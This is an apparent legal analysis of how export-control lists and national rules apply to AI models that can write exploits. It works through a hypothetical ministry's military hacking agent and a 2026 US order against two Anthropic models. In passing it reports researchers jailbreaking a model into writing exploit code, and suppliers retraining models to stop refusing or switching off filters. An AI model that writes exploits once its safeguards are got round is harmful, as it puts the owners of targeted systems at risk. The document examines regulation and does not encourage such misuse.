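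A note to ML21.b.5 gives examples of what it covers, including software designed to "destroy, damage, degrade or disrupt" items on the Munitions List, and the reconnaissance and command software that goes with it. An enemy's logistics network may run on ordinary office computers that are not on that list. An exporter probably can't avoid control by arguing that its software targets only such computers, because the members have agreed that lists introduced by "includes" only give examples. Another note excludes vulnerability disclosure and incident response, but only for non-military defence.

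The 2022 edition is no longer the latest; the current one includes changes agreed in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes for lasers, cameras, parachutes and several other goods, but none for the cyber entries. The statement is only a summary, and the members planned to meet again in December 2026, so counsel should check the wording in force.

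### How the wording came about

The members added the intrusion software entries in December 2013, after proposals by France and the United Kingdom, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*. The main concern was commercial spyware, which companies were selling to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The entries concentrate on generation, delivery and control because a typical product built a spyware program for a chosen phone, delivered it to the phone and gave an operator a console to control it.

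Security researchers objected that the entries also described their own work. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, sends it to a software company in another country and explains how it works. The explanation closely resembles technology for developing intrusion software. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that the new controls implicitly involved vulnerabilities and exploits, which export rules had not previously regulated.

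The dispute peaked in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules in the Federal Register (2015), the government's official journal, for putting the entries into American law. The rules would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada. After companies and researchers protested, the government dropped the rules and sought to renegotiate the text with the other members.

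The original wording, recorded in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016*, covered the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it. A defender who connects to malware to study it is arguably communicating with it. In 2017 the members replaced these terms with "command and control". They also exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the technology entries, and added a note to 4.D.4 for software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner. They barely changed the definition of intrusion software, as a copy of the 2013 text in The Mail Archive shows.

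In 2021, eight years after the original decision, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses dual-use exports (BIS) issued a rule based on the amended text. BIS (2022) justified the controls in its final rule on the grounds that the tools could be used for surveillance, espionage or disrupting networks. The members added the military entry after the original decision, in December 2019, according to the security researcher Olejnik.

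None of these negotiations dealt with a product that can write exploits but also do hundreds of other things. The drafters could assume that any tool able to generate intrusion software would be built for that purpose, but a general model can generate it without being built to do so.

### A procedure for classifying an item

Counsel can ask these questions in order:

1. What will cross a border? Sending a file by e-mail is a transfer just as shipping a disk is.
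2. Is the item software, technology or a complete system?
3. Does it generate, command or deliver intrusion software? If it does none of these, 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 do not apply.
4. Did someone specially design or modify it for that function, or is it merely able to perform it? If it is merely able, the two entries still do not apply.
5. If it is technology, is it "required" for a listed item, or does it help someone develop intrusion software?
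6. Did someone specially design or modify it for military offensive cyber operations? Counsel has to ask this even if the answers so far have all been no.
7. If an entry applies, does an exemption release the item?

Question 2 is already hard to answer for a file of weights. The lists define software as one or more programs in a tangible medium, and the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines a program as "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" on a computer. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a separate program uses them in its calculations. Under a literal reading of these definitions, the file alone is not software, but the package a customer installs is, because it includes both the weights and the program that runs them.

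The weights might instead count as technology, since the lists' examples of technical data include "models, formulae, tables". The drafters probably had engineering models in mind, but they did not limit the word. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kolja Brockmann similarly thinks states could control AI models under either heading. He also thinks many states are unclear about how the rules apply.

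Whether a model is classified as software or technology matters because the tests and exemptions differ. The main test is "specially designed or modified" for software and usually "required" for technology.

The Dual-Use List's entry for "neural computers" covers hardware built to imitate neurons, so it does not apply to a file of weights, even though people call the models neural networks.

### Designed for the function or merely able to perform it

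For a general model, most of the dispute is about question 4. The lists give special meanings only to terms in quotation marks. "Specially designed" is not marked this way in the lists, so it takes its ordinary meaning. In ordinary English, something that just happens to be good at a function is not specially designed for it.

Other entries support this reading. The Munitions List covers laser systems "specially designed" to destroy a target, but it covers particle beam systems "capable of" doing so. The members evidently knew how to write a capability test, but they did not include one in 4.D.4.

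Brockmann describes the test more broadly, saying that software can meet it by enabling a specific function of a listed item and that some states apply it more strictly than others. Mythos Preview enables people to generate exploits. But if that were enough, the entry would also cover the compilers and text editors that exploit writers use, so the maker's purpose must also matter.

Brockmann suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of a model's development: setting the goals, preparing the training data, choosing the learning method and training the weights. For a model that can write exploits, an official could ask whether the developer's plans mentioned exploits, whether its staff collected and labelled examples of them, and whether the training rewarded the model for breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for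 these skills would support judging the model "merely able" to write exploits, although an official might want to see the training records.

A harder case is a developer that trains a general model on a million tasks, of which twenty thousand reward it for producing a working exploit. One authority could say that the developer designed the model for general work and that 2% of the tasks do not change this. Another could reply that those tasks were there solely to make the model better at exploits, and that "specially" does not mean "only". In favour of the lenient view, "specially" suggests a feature that sets a product apart, and a small share of security training hardly does that if every leading developer includes it. This argument weakens as the share grows, and the lists set no threshold at which it fails.

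"Modified" is a little clearer. For one group of miscellaneous military equipment, the Munitions List defines it as any change that gives a civilian item military capabilities equivalent to those of a specially designed one. The definition does not apply to software, but it is useful because it depends on a change's effect rather than its size. A supplier that retrains a model to stop refusing requests for exploits may alter very few of the weights, yet the change has a significant effect and an obvious purpose.

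Switching off a separate filter is more debatable. Because the weights stay the same, the supplier has modified only the system around the model, but 4.A.5 covers systems. An authority could rely on that entry to control a version without the filter, while the supplier would answer that it had only removed an obstacle and had designed nothing.

### When technology is "required"

Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". It can meet this test even if other products also use it. Brockmann thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the test because they have many other uses, even when the finished model is a listed item.

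The weights of a general model would probably fail the test too. If the model's skill at exploits comes from general programming and reasoning ability, nobody can point to the part of the file that is peculiarly responsible for it. The answer is different for an adapter (a small additional file of weights that changes how a model behaves) trained only on exploits. It is a separate item with a single function, so a company that sends one abroad should expect an official to treat it as listed, even if the model it attaches to is not.

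Entry 4.E.1.a, which covers technology for the listed systems and software, refers to the General Technology Note, where the "required" test appears, but entry 4.E.1.c does not. A strict authority could therefore argue that information for developing intrusion software need only be "specific" and "necessary" to be controlled, since that is how the lists define technology in general. However, in a general discussion of technology controls, Brockmann treats "required" as a condition of all of them.

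The weights of a general model should fall outside 4.E.1.c on either view, because people wrote exploits for decades without them. The model's replies, however, can fall under the entry. If a foreign customer asks how to exploit a particular flaw and receives a correct explanation, that explanation is specific information for developing intrusion software. It would count as technology if an engineer had written it, and the entry does not require a human author.

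### Exemptions

An item is "in the public domain" if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not rule out the exemption. A licence that lets anyone pass the weights on but forbids criminal use probably doesn't either, because it restricts use, not dissemination. A licence that forbids passing them to certain countries does restrict dissemination, so the exemption would be doubtful.

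The General Software Note also exempts software that shops or websites sell from stock to anyone, if users can install it without substantial help from the supplier. A downloadable model might qualify, but a hosted service fits the exemption poorly because the customer installs nothing. A supplier that sells its strongest model only to approved security teams is taking a sensible safety measure, but it can lose the exemption because it is no longer selling "without restriction".

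The exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response are narrower than their names suggest. On the dual-use list, they apply to technology under 4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c, but not to the systems and software in 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The exemption therefore covers an agent that sends a bug report to the foreign company that maintains the software, but not one that sends the same report to a ministry that wants to exploit the flaw.

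The 2022 text defines incident response as exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with those dealing with it. The definition in Britain's military list adds "or software", which helps a British company that wants to send a cleaning tool as well as advice. Other governments may not accept this wider definition for their own exporters.

### Results for the ministry's operation

The table assumes that the base model's training was general and that something crosses a border.

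| Item | Likely result | Where a stricter authority could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the general model | Not listed, because the model is merely able to write exploits | 4.D.4, if part of the training rewarded exploits |
| Hosted service | Not listed as a product; counsel has to look at what customers receive | 4.E.1.c, for replies that explain how to write an exploit |
| Configured agent | ML21.b.5, because the ministry built it for a military attack | Little room to differ; 4.D.4 may also describe it |
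| Exploit | ML21.b.5, if written for the operation; not 4.D.4 | 4.D.4 as well, if it installs other intrusion software |
| Variant tuned to write exploits for security firms | 4.D.4 | ML21.b.5 as well, if armed forces were among the intended customers |
| Open-weight release of the general model | Not listed, and in the public domain anyway | Exemption fails if the licence restricts who may receive copies |

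The two lists differ most in how they treat the exploit. The code is on neither list if a security firm writes it to test a client's warehouse server, but the same code is military software if the agent writes it to disable the enemy's server. To classify it, an official has to know who asked for it and why.

The ministry can also export the agent without noticing, by uploading its attack tools to the supplier's computers in another country. This sends military software abroad, even though the ministry is the customer. The ministry's lawyers should settle this with their own licensing authority before the upload.

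The tuned variant's classification depends on what the supplier trained it to do. If it was tuned only to find flaws and propose repairs, it does not generate intrusion software, so it fails question 3. Tuning it to turn those flaws into working exploits means that it does generate intrusion software, and 4.D.4 has no exception for customers who test only their own networks. A supplier could put the two skills in separate products and license only the one that writes exploits, but this separation would make little difference if the bug-finding model could write exploits almost as well.

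The variant's developer needs a licence to sell it to one vetted hospital abroad, but if the developer puts the weights online for everyone, the public-domain exemption removes them from 4.D.4. The exemption is meant to keep export law from obstructing open publication, but here it applies to the less controlled release. Its definition of public domain refers to software that someone "has" made available, so it probably does not cover a private copy sent to a foreign partner a week before publication.

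Publication is less certain to release military software from control. The Munitions List exempts public-domain technology under ML22 but has no matching exemption in ML21, the software entry. The General Software Note appears at the front of the Dual-Use List but refers to "the Lists" in the plural. Counsel could argue that it therefore applies to both, but a developer who relied on that argument to publish a tool made for a military attack would be taking a considerable risk.

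An unlisted item may still need a licence because of who will use it or how. Brockmann describes "catch-all" controls on such items, which apply to uses connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. If the ministry's country were under such an embargo, the supplier could not assume that an unlisted model needed no licence.

### Proposals for an entry based on capability

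The design test can treat two equally dangerous models differently. If one company trains a model to write exploits and another company's model gains the same skill as a by-product of its training, a foreign buyer can do the same damage with either. This is the best argument for an entry based on what a model can do.

Brockmann suggests that the Wassenaar members or the EU could add entries to their control lists for specific sensitive AI technologies, with parameters that make models and training data easier to classify. His example is facial recognition. A similar entry for cyber capability might cover any model that completes a specified cyber range, or that writes working exploits for a set share of known software vulnerabilities.

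The lists already use numerical thresholds for hardware. A digital computer is listed if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate *R*, multiplies it by a factor *W* (0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others) and adds the results:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Two testers may classify the same model differently, whereas two engineers working from the same specifications will get the same answer. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the entry covers any model that finishes the range at least once, a tester who makes one attempt has a 10% chance of classifying it as listed, and a tester who makes ten has about a 65% chance. The entry would have to specify the number of attempts, as well as the tools, the amount of compute and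 the safeguards, since each affects the score.

A threshold would also go out of date quickly at the rate of improvement AISI's tests show. A limit set in 2025 to cover only exceptional models would now cover most leading models, including those that companies use mainly for office work. The members revise the lists only once a year.

Brockmann's own main reservation is that controls on all transfers of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The objection that researchers made in 2015 also applies more strongly to AI models, because those that write exploits also find and repair flaws. A hospital abroad would remain exposed while it waited for a licence, and criminals could meanwhile use an open-weight model without one.

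A narrower entry could cover only models that pass a capability test and whose suppliers have removed the safeguards against misuse. It would exclude ordinary office versions and cover those most useful to an attacker. But it would do little to control open-weight models, since users can download the weights and remove the safeguards themselves.

Brockmann has two other suggestions that avoid a threshold. States could publish guidance on when models meet the "specially designed" and "required" tests, and they could extend controls on military end use to more high-risk destinations and buyers. Guidance seems the most useful first step because a government can issue it alone, and exporters could then at least learn how their own authority interprets the existing text. It would not settle whether the design test is the right one.

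### Russia as a member, China outside

Any change to the lists needs the agreement of all 42 members. The WTO describes their decisions as politically binding, so a member that ignores one does not break a treaty. Governments also adopt changes at different speeds. Collin Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* warned exporters that methods and interpretations could differ between states. That warning concerned spyware, which the drafters had specifically considered.

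Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block a new entry. The European Commission (2025) reported that the international export control groups had agreed few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine had made decisions difficult. The 2025 meeting did agree on some changes, including ones on lasers and parachutes. An entry on AI models with offensive cyber skills would be much harder to agree on, since Russia and several Western members want those skills for their own forces.

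Some members have begun to act without full agreement. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the EU's list in November 2025 included, for the first time, items that the international groups had not agreed on. EU states had accepted extra commitments among themselves. An update in September 2026 continued this practice, adding chipmaking equipment and advanced computing hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). A group of like-minded states could list AI models in the same way, although a supplier might then move its exports to a member outside the group.

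China is not a member, so the lists do not commit it to control Kimi K3 or any later model from a Chinese company. Non-members can copy the lists, and China also has its own controls, for which it decides what to restrict and for whose benefit. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it would require exporters to register 40 more products before export, some of them in AI, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

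The short lag between closed and open-weight models makes this worse. It would be unusually fast for the members to agree on a capability entry at one December meeting and for every government to adopt it by the following summer. Even on that schedule, a foreign ministry that was refused a licence for an American model might by then be able to download an equally good Chinese one.

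## Applying national export controls to models and to online access

National export rules determine which buyers of a listed item need a licence, and most governments also have powers over unlisted goods and software. In June 2026 the US government used such powers, without relying on any list entry, to order Anthropic to keep two models from all foreigners worldwide.

### The American exception for security work

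In October 2021, BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing bureau, issued a rule adding the intrusion software entries to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Like the 2015 proposal, the rule requires a licence for every country except Canada. It is far milder in practice because a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets companies send most listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence.

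ACE does not cover countries under full embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. Exports to government buyers in a larger group of countries, including China and Russia, generally need a licence. Exports to private buyers in many of those countries need one too, with exceptions for banks, insurers and hospitals and for reporting vulnerabilities.

An exporter also can't rely on ACE if it has reason to know that the buyer will interfere with an information system without its owner's permission. A security firm testing a client's network has that permission, but the ministry would not have the enemy's. An American company would therefore need a licence to sell the ministry a listed exploit-writing tool for the logistics operation, even if the ministry belonged to a close ally. An agent or exploit specially designed for a military attack may instead fall under the State Department's arms regulations,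 where ACE does not apply.

A general model probably falls outside these entries even if it can write exploits, for the reasons that apply to the Wassenaar text. Whether its supplier needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the American control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless their weights were published. A model's skill at writing exploits did not affect whether the entry covered it.

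In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed the entry for model weights only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although some commentators describe the 2025 announcement as a repeal. The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the government chose a different approach.

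### The EU's control on unlisted surveillance tools

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items. A national authority can require a licence by telling an exporter that such an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a purpose has to tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

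Article 5 does not cover a defence ministry's hacking agent, even though it mentions IHL. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as ones specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An agent that wipes convoy schedules does not surveil people, and a general model is not specially designed to do so. Article 5 would matter if a company built the same model into a product for reading activists' phones.

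Article 4 of the regulation is more relevant to the ministry. If the ministry's country is under an arms embargo, an authority can require a licence for an unlisted item that the buyer will incorporate into listed military equipment. A copy of a general model built into the logistics agent fits that description fairly well. Without an embargo, exporting the general model from the EU would probably not require a licence.

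### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and sold both as hosted services. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software.

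Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester had found only a handful of minor, already known flaws.

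Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday 12 June. His letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

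Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed letter", which BIS uses to tell a particular company, usually in private, that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment normally involved in a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says BIS had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

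The letter also applied to "deemed exports". Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a Polish engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on a temporary visa.

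Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not mention. A passport check at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies had built the models into internal tools, customer products and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. The supplier may see only that a company's server has sent a request, not the nationality of the person behind it.

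On 26 June Lutnick eased the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The letter left Fable 5 restricted.

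Commerce withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick said he lifted the ban on Fable 5 because the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

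### The powers Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

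Section 744.22 matches the government's stated fear but fits the scope of the order badly. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. A worldwide requirement makes some sense if officials expect those services to buy access through a third country. Semafor reported American concern about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. But Hoefer cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the account of a China-linked group using Mythos rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it. The risk of diversion is also a poor reason to lock out the company's own foreign researchers, since the company might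 have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

Four House members from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick in Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They read section 4817 as requiring an interagency and public notice process before the department treats something as an emerging technology, and they asked whether it had followed that process. They also asked whether openly available models had the same ability and whether officials had tested them by the same standard.

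Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). That is a reasonable answer for section 744.22(b), which provides for such letters. The question about section 4817 remains open, because a department that relies on an additional power would ordinarily also have to meet that power's conditions.

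Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive and said it relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that a government won't accept, but they make the missing evaluation more important.

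### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair statutory process. It mainly objected that the directive was disproportionate. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, nearly all new releases would stop.

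According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible, and the settlement did not require one.

Anthropic later ran the Amazon examples on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and a subscription could check it. The result seriously weakens the case for treating the jailbreak as an emergency. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos 5 itself, because a test of one easy exploit can't show that an adversary would gain nothing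 from the full model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### A licence requirement is not a weapons finding

The order made both models subject to licensing as sensitive civilian technology. Neither power Lutnick cited required him to find that the models were weapons, and the United States licenses arms under separate regulations. Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon", but he was describing the danger in a public argument.

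Export controls based on the risk of military-intelligence use give even less reason to treat a model as a weapon under weapons law. An intelligence service that uses a model to copy an enemy's files is only spying, and a translation program could pose the same kind of risk of being diverted to military intelligence.

The partial release also shows that the order depended little on what the models were. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted a list of customers. The more restricted Fable 5 stayed off the market for four more days. Under weapons law, approving a different hospital to use a tool doesn't change the tool's classification. An allied ministry's lawyers would have had the same reasons to review the logistics agent on 11 June, 13 June and 1 July.

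The practical effect on the ministry would still have been severe. If it had built the agent on Mythos 5 and started the operation on the afternoon of 12 June, it could have lost access to the model halfway through. The partial release would not have helped, because the annex named American institutions.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When the ministry uses an American supplier's hosted model, the weights never leave the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The EAR defines an export mainly as sending or taking an item out of the country, so Commerce has to identify the item that left.

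BIS had answered similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of technology that a customer creates with it and downloads. In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to the provider's foreign IT staff, so the provider needed no deemed export licences for them. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the case of a hosted model, BIS concluded that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export of that software.

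These opinions dealt with particular facts and did not set out full rules for cloud services, and an agency can change its mind. But companies had relied on the opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote his letter. In the passages that Bloomberg, Reuters and the law firms describe, he did not explain why a language model should be treated differently.

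The deemed export rule is no easier to apply to a user inside the United States, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A person who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code. The argument does not cover an employee who can open the weights file. If the weights are controlled technology, giving a foreign engineer access to them is an ordinary deemed export, so restricting that access was probably the soundest part of the June order.

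Commerce could reply that a user can extract the technology through the model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. In response, the essay compares the model's answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, even though skilled people can work backwards from it towards the source code. Distillation also takes many queries, so the risk would justify limits on volume or on suspicious accounts better than a ban on a Canadian accountant who asks ten questions a day.

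Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's replies could themselves be controlled technology under the EAR, much as they could under the Wassenaar entries. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, since the supplier certainly sends the replies to the user. As the Harvard essay observes, though, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their outputs would help someone develop. A control on outputs would have let Anthropic keep answering unrelated questions, such as those about tax forms.

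It is also uncertain who exports an exploit that a hosted model writes. By analogy with the 2009 opinion, the customer would be the exporter, because it created the exploit on the supplier's computers and then downloaded it. But that opinion assumed that the provider supplied only computing power. Here the supplier's model does most of the creative work, and the customer may have typed only one sentence. The supplier's lawyers should therefore assume that BIS might hold it responsible.

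In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over online access. The bill would let BIS require a licence for a foreign person to use an item under American export jurisdiction over a network, if the Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Critics of the June order argue that BIS does not already have this power, since the bill would otherwise be pointless. The inference is fair but limited, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours the bill, says that it would "clarify" BIS's authority, but also reports that BIS does not read its current powers as covering cloud services.

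The sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent American chips. The Senate version mentions remote access for training models capable of offensive cyber operations, which is different from using a model that someone else has trained. Its definition of a foreign person of concern is also narrower than the scope of Lutnick's order. According to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), the definition covers those from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

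Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that each day without Fable 5 left its engineers idle and threatened its survival. A week later Commerce withdrew the order, which removed most of the practical reason for an injunction.

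Under the export rules as written, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export of the model, but a reply can be an export if it contains listed software or technology. The other agencies' powers would not have been an easy substitute. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's replies.

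### Online access under EU law and China's draft

The EU regulation defines export to include sending software or technology abroad electronically and "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. A supplier that puts a downloadable file of weights on a server for a foreign customer has clearly made it available. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that the customer can run but not copy. In everyday English, a company makes its software available when it lets people use it online, but the phrase "such software and technology" suggests that the recipient must be able to obtain the software or technology itself.

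A narrow reading fits better with treating technology as information that someone can acquire, but a European supplier should ask its national authority before relying on that reading. The dispute matters only if the model is listed or the authority has required a licence under a catch-all control. The EU regulation has no general deemed-export rule like the American one, so a Polish supplier would not normally need an export licence to let a Canadian employee use its model in Warsaw.

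China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover deploying abroad AI models that contain restricted technology, but explicitly exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access to it.

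The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government affairs. That group seems unlikely to include a general model sold to the public, though it would almost certainly include the Chinese defence ministry's own logistics agent.

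| Rule | Sending a copy of the weights abroad | Letting a foreign customer use the hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| US letter of 12 June 2026, now withdrawn | Licence for every destination | Licence, even if the customer is in the United States |
| Ordinary US practice | No entry for weights since November 2026; the destination, buyer or use may still require a licence | Probably not an export of the model, though a reply may be one |
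| EU regulation | Licence if the model is listed or a catch-all applies | Unclear, because of the words "making available" |
| China's draft | Licence or ban if the model contains listed technology | Outside the draft |

The Chinese draft aims to keep know-how at home, so it can let companies sell a model's answers, which teach customers little about how to build the model. A government trying to stop an enemy from hacking would have to consider the answers too. Under the draft, a foreign government ministry could plan a cyber operation through a Chinese company's website without an export licence, while the company might need one to install the same model in the ministry's data centre. The draft would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so the ministry could keep using weights that Chinese developers had published.

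### American rules since July

The main US framework for new models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, a threat that makes the process only partly voluntary.

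In August, five Democratic senators asked for clearer rules (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, they gave officials 30 days to explain the standards they use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict its release, its export or foreigners' access to it (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

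In November BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

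BIS attached the condition to the shipment of the chips, which is clearly an export, so it did not have to claim that logging in to a remote computer is one too. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes no control on using a finished model, and the same rule deleted the entry for model weights. By the end of November, American law therefore controlled remote computing more than it had in June, and models themselves less.

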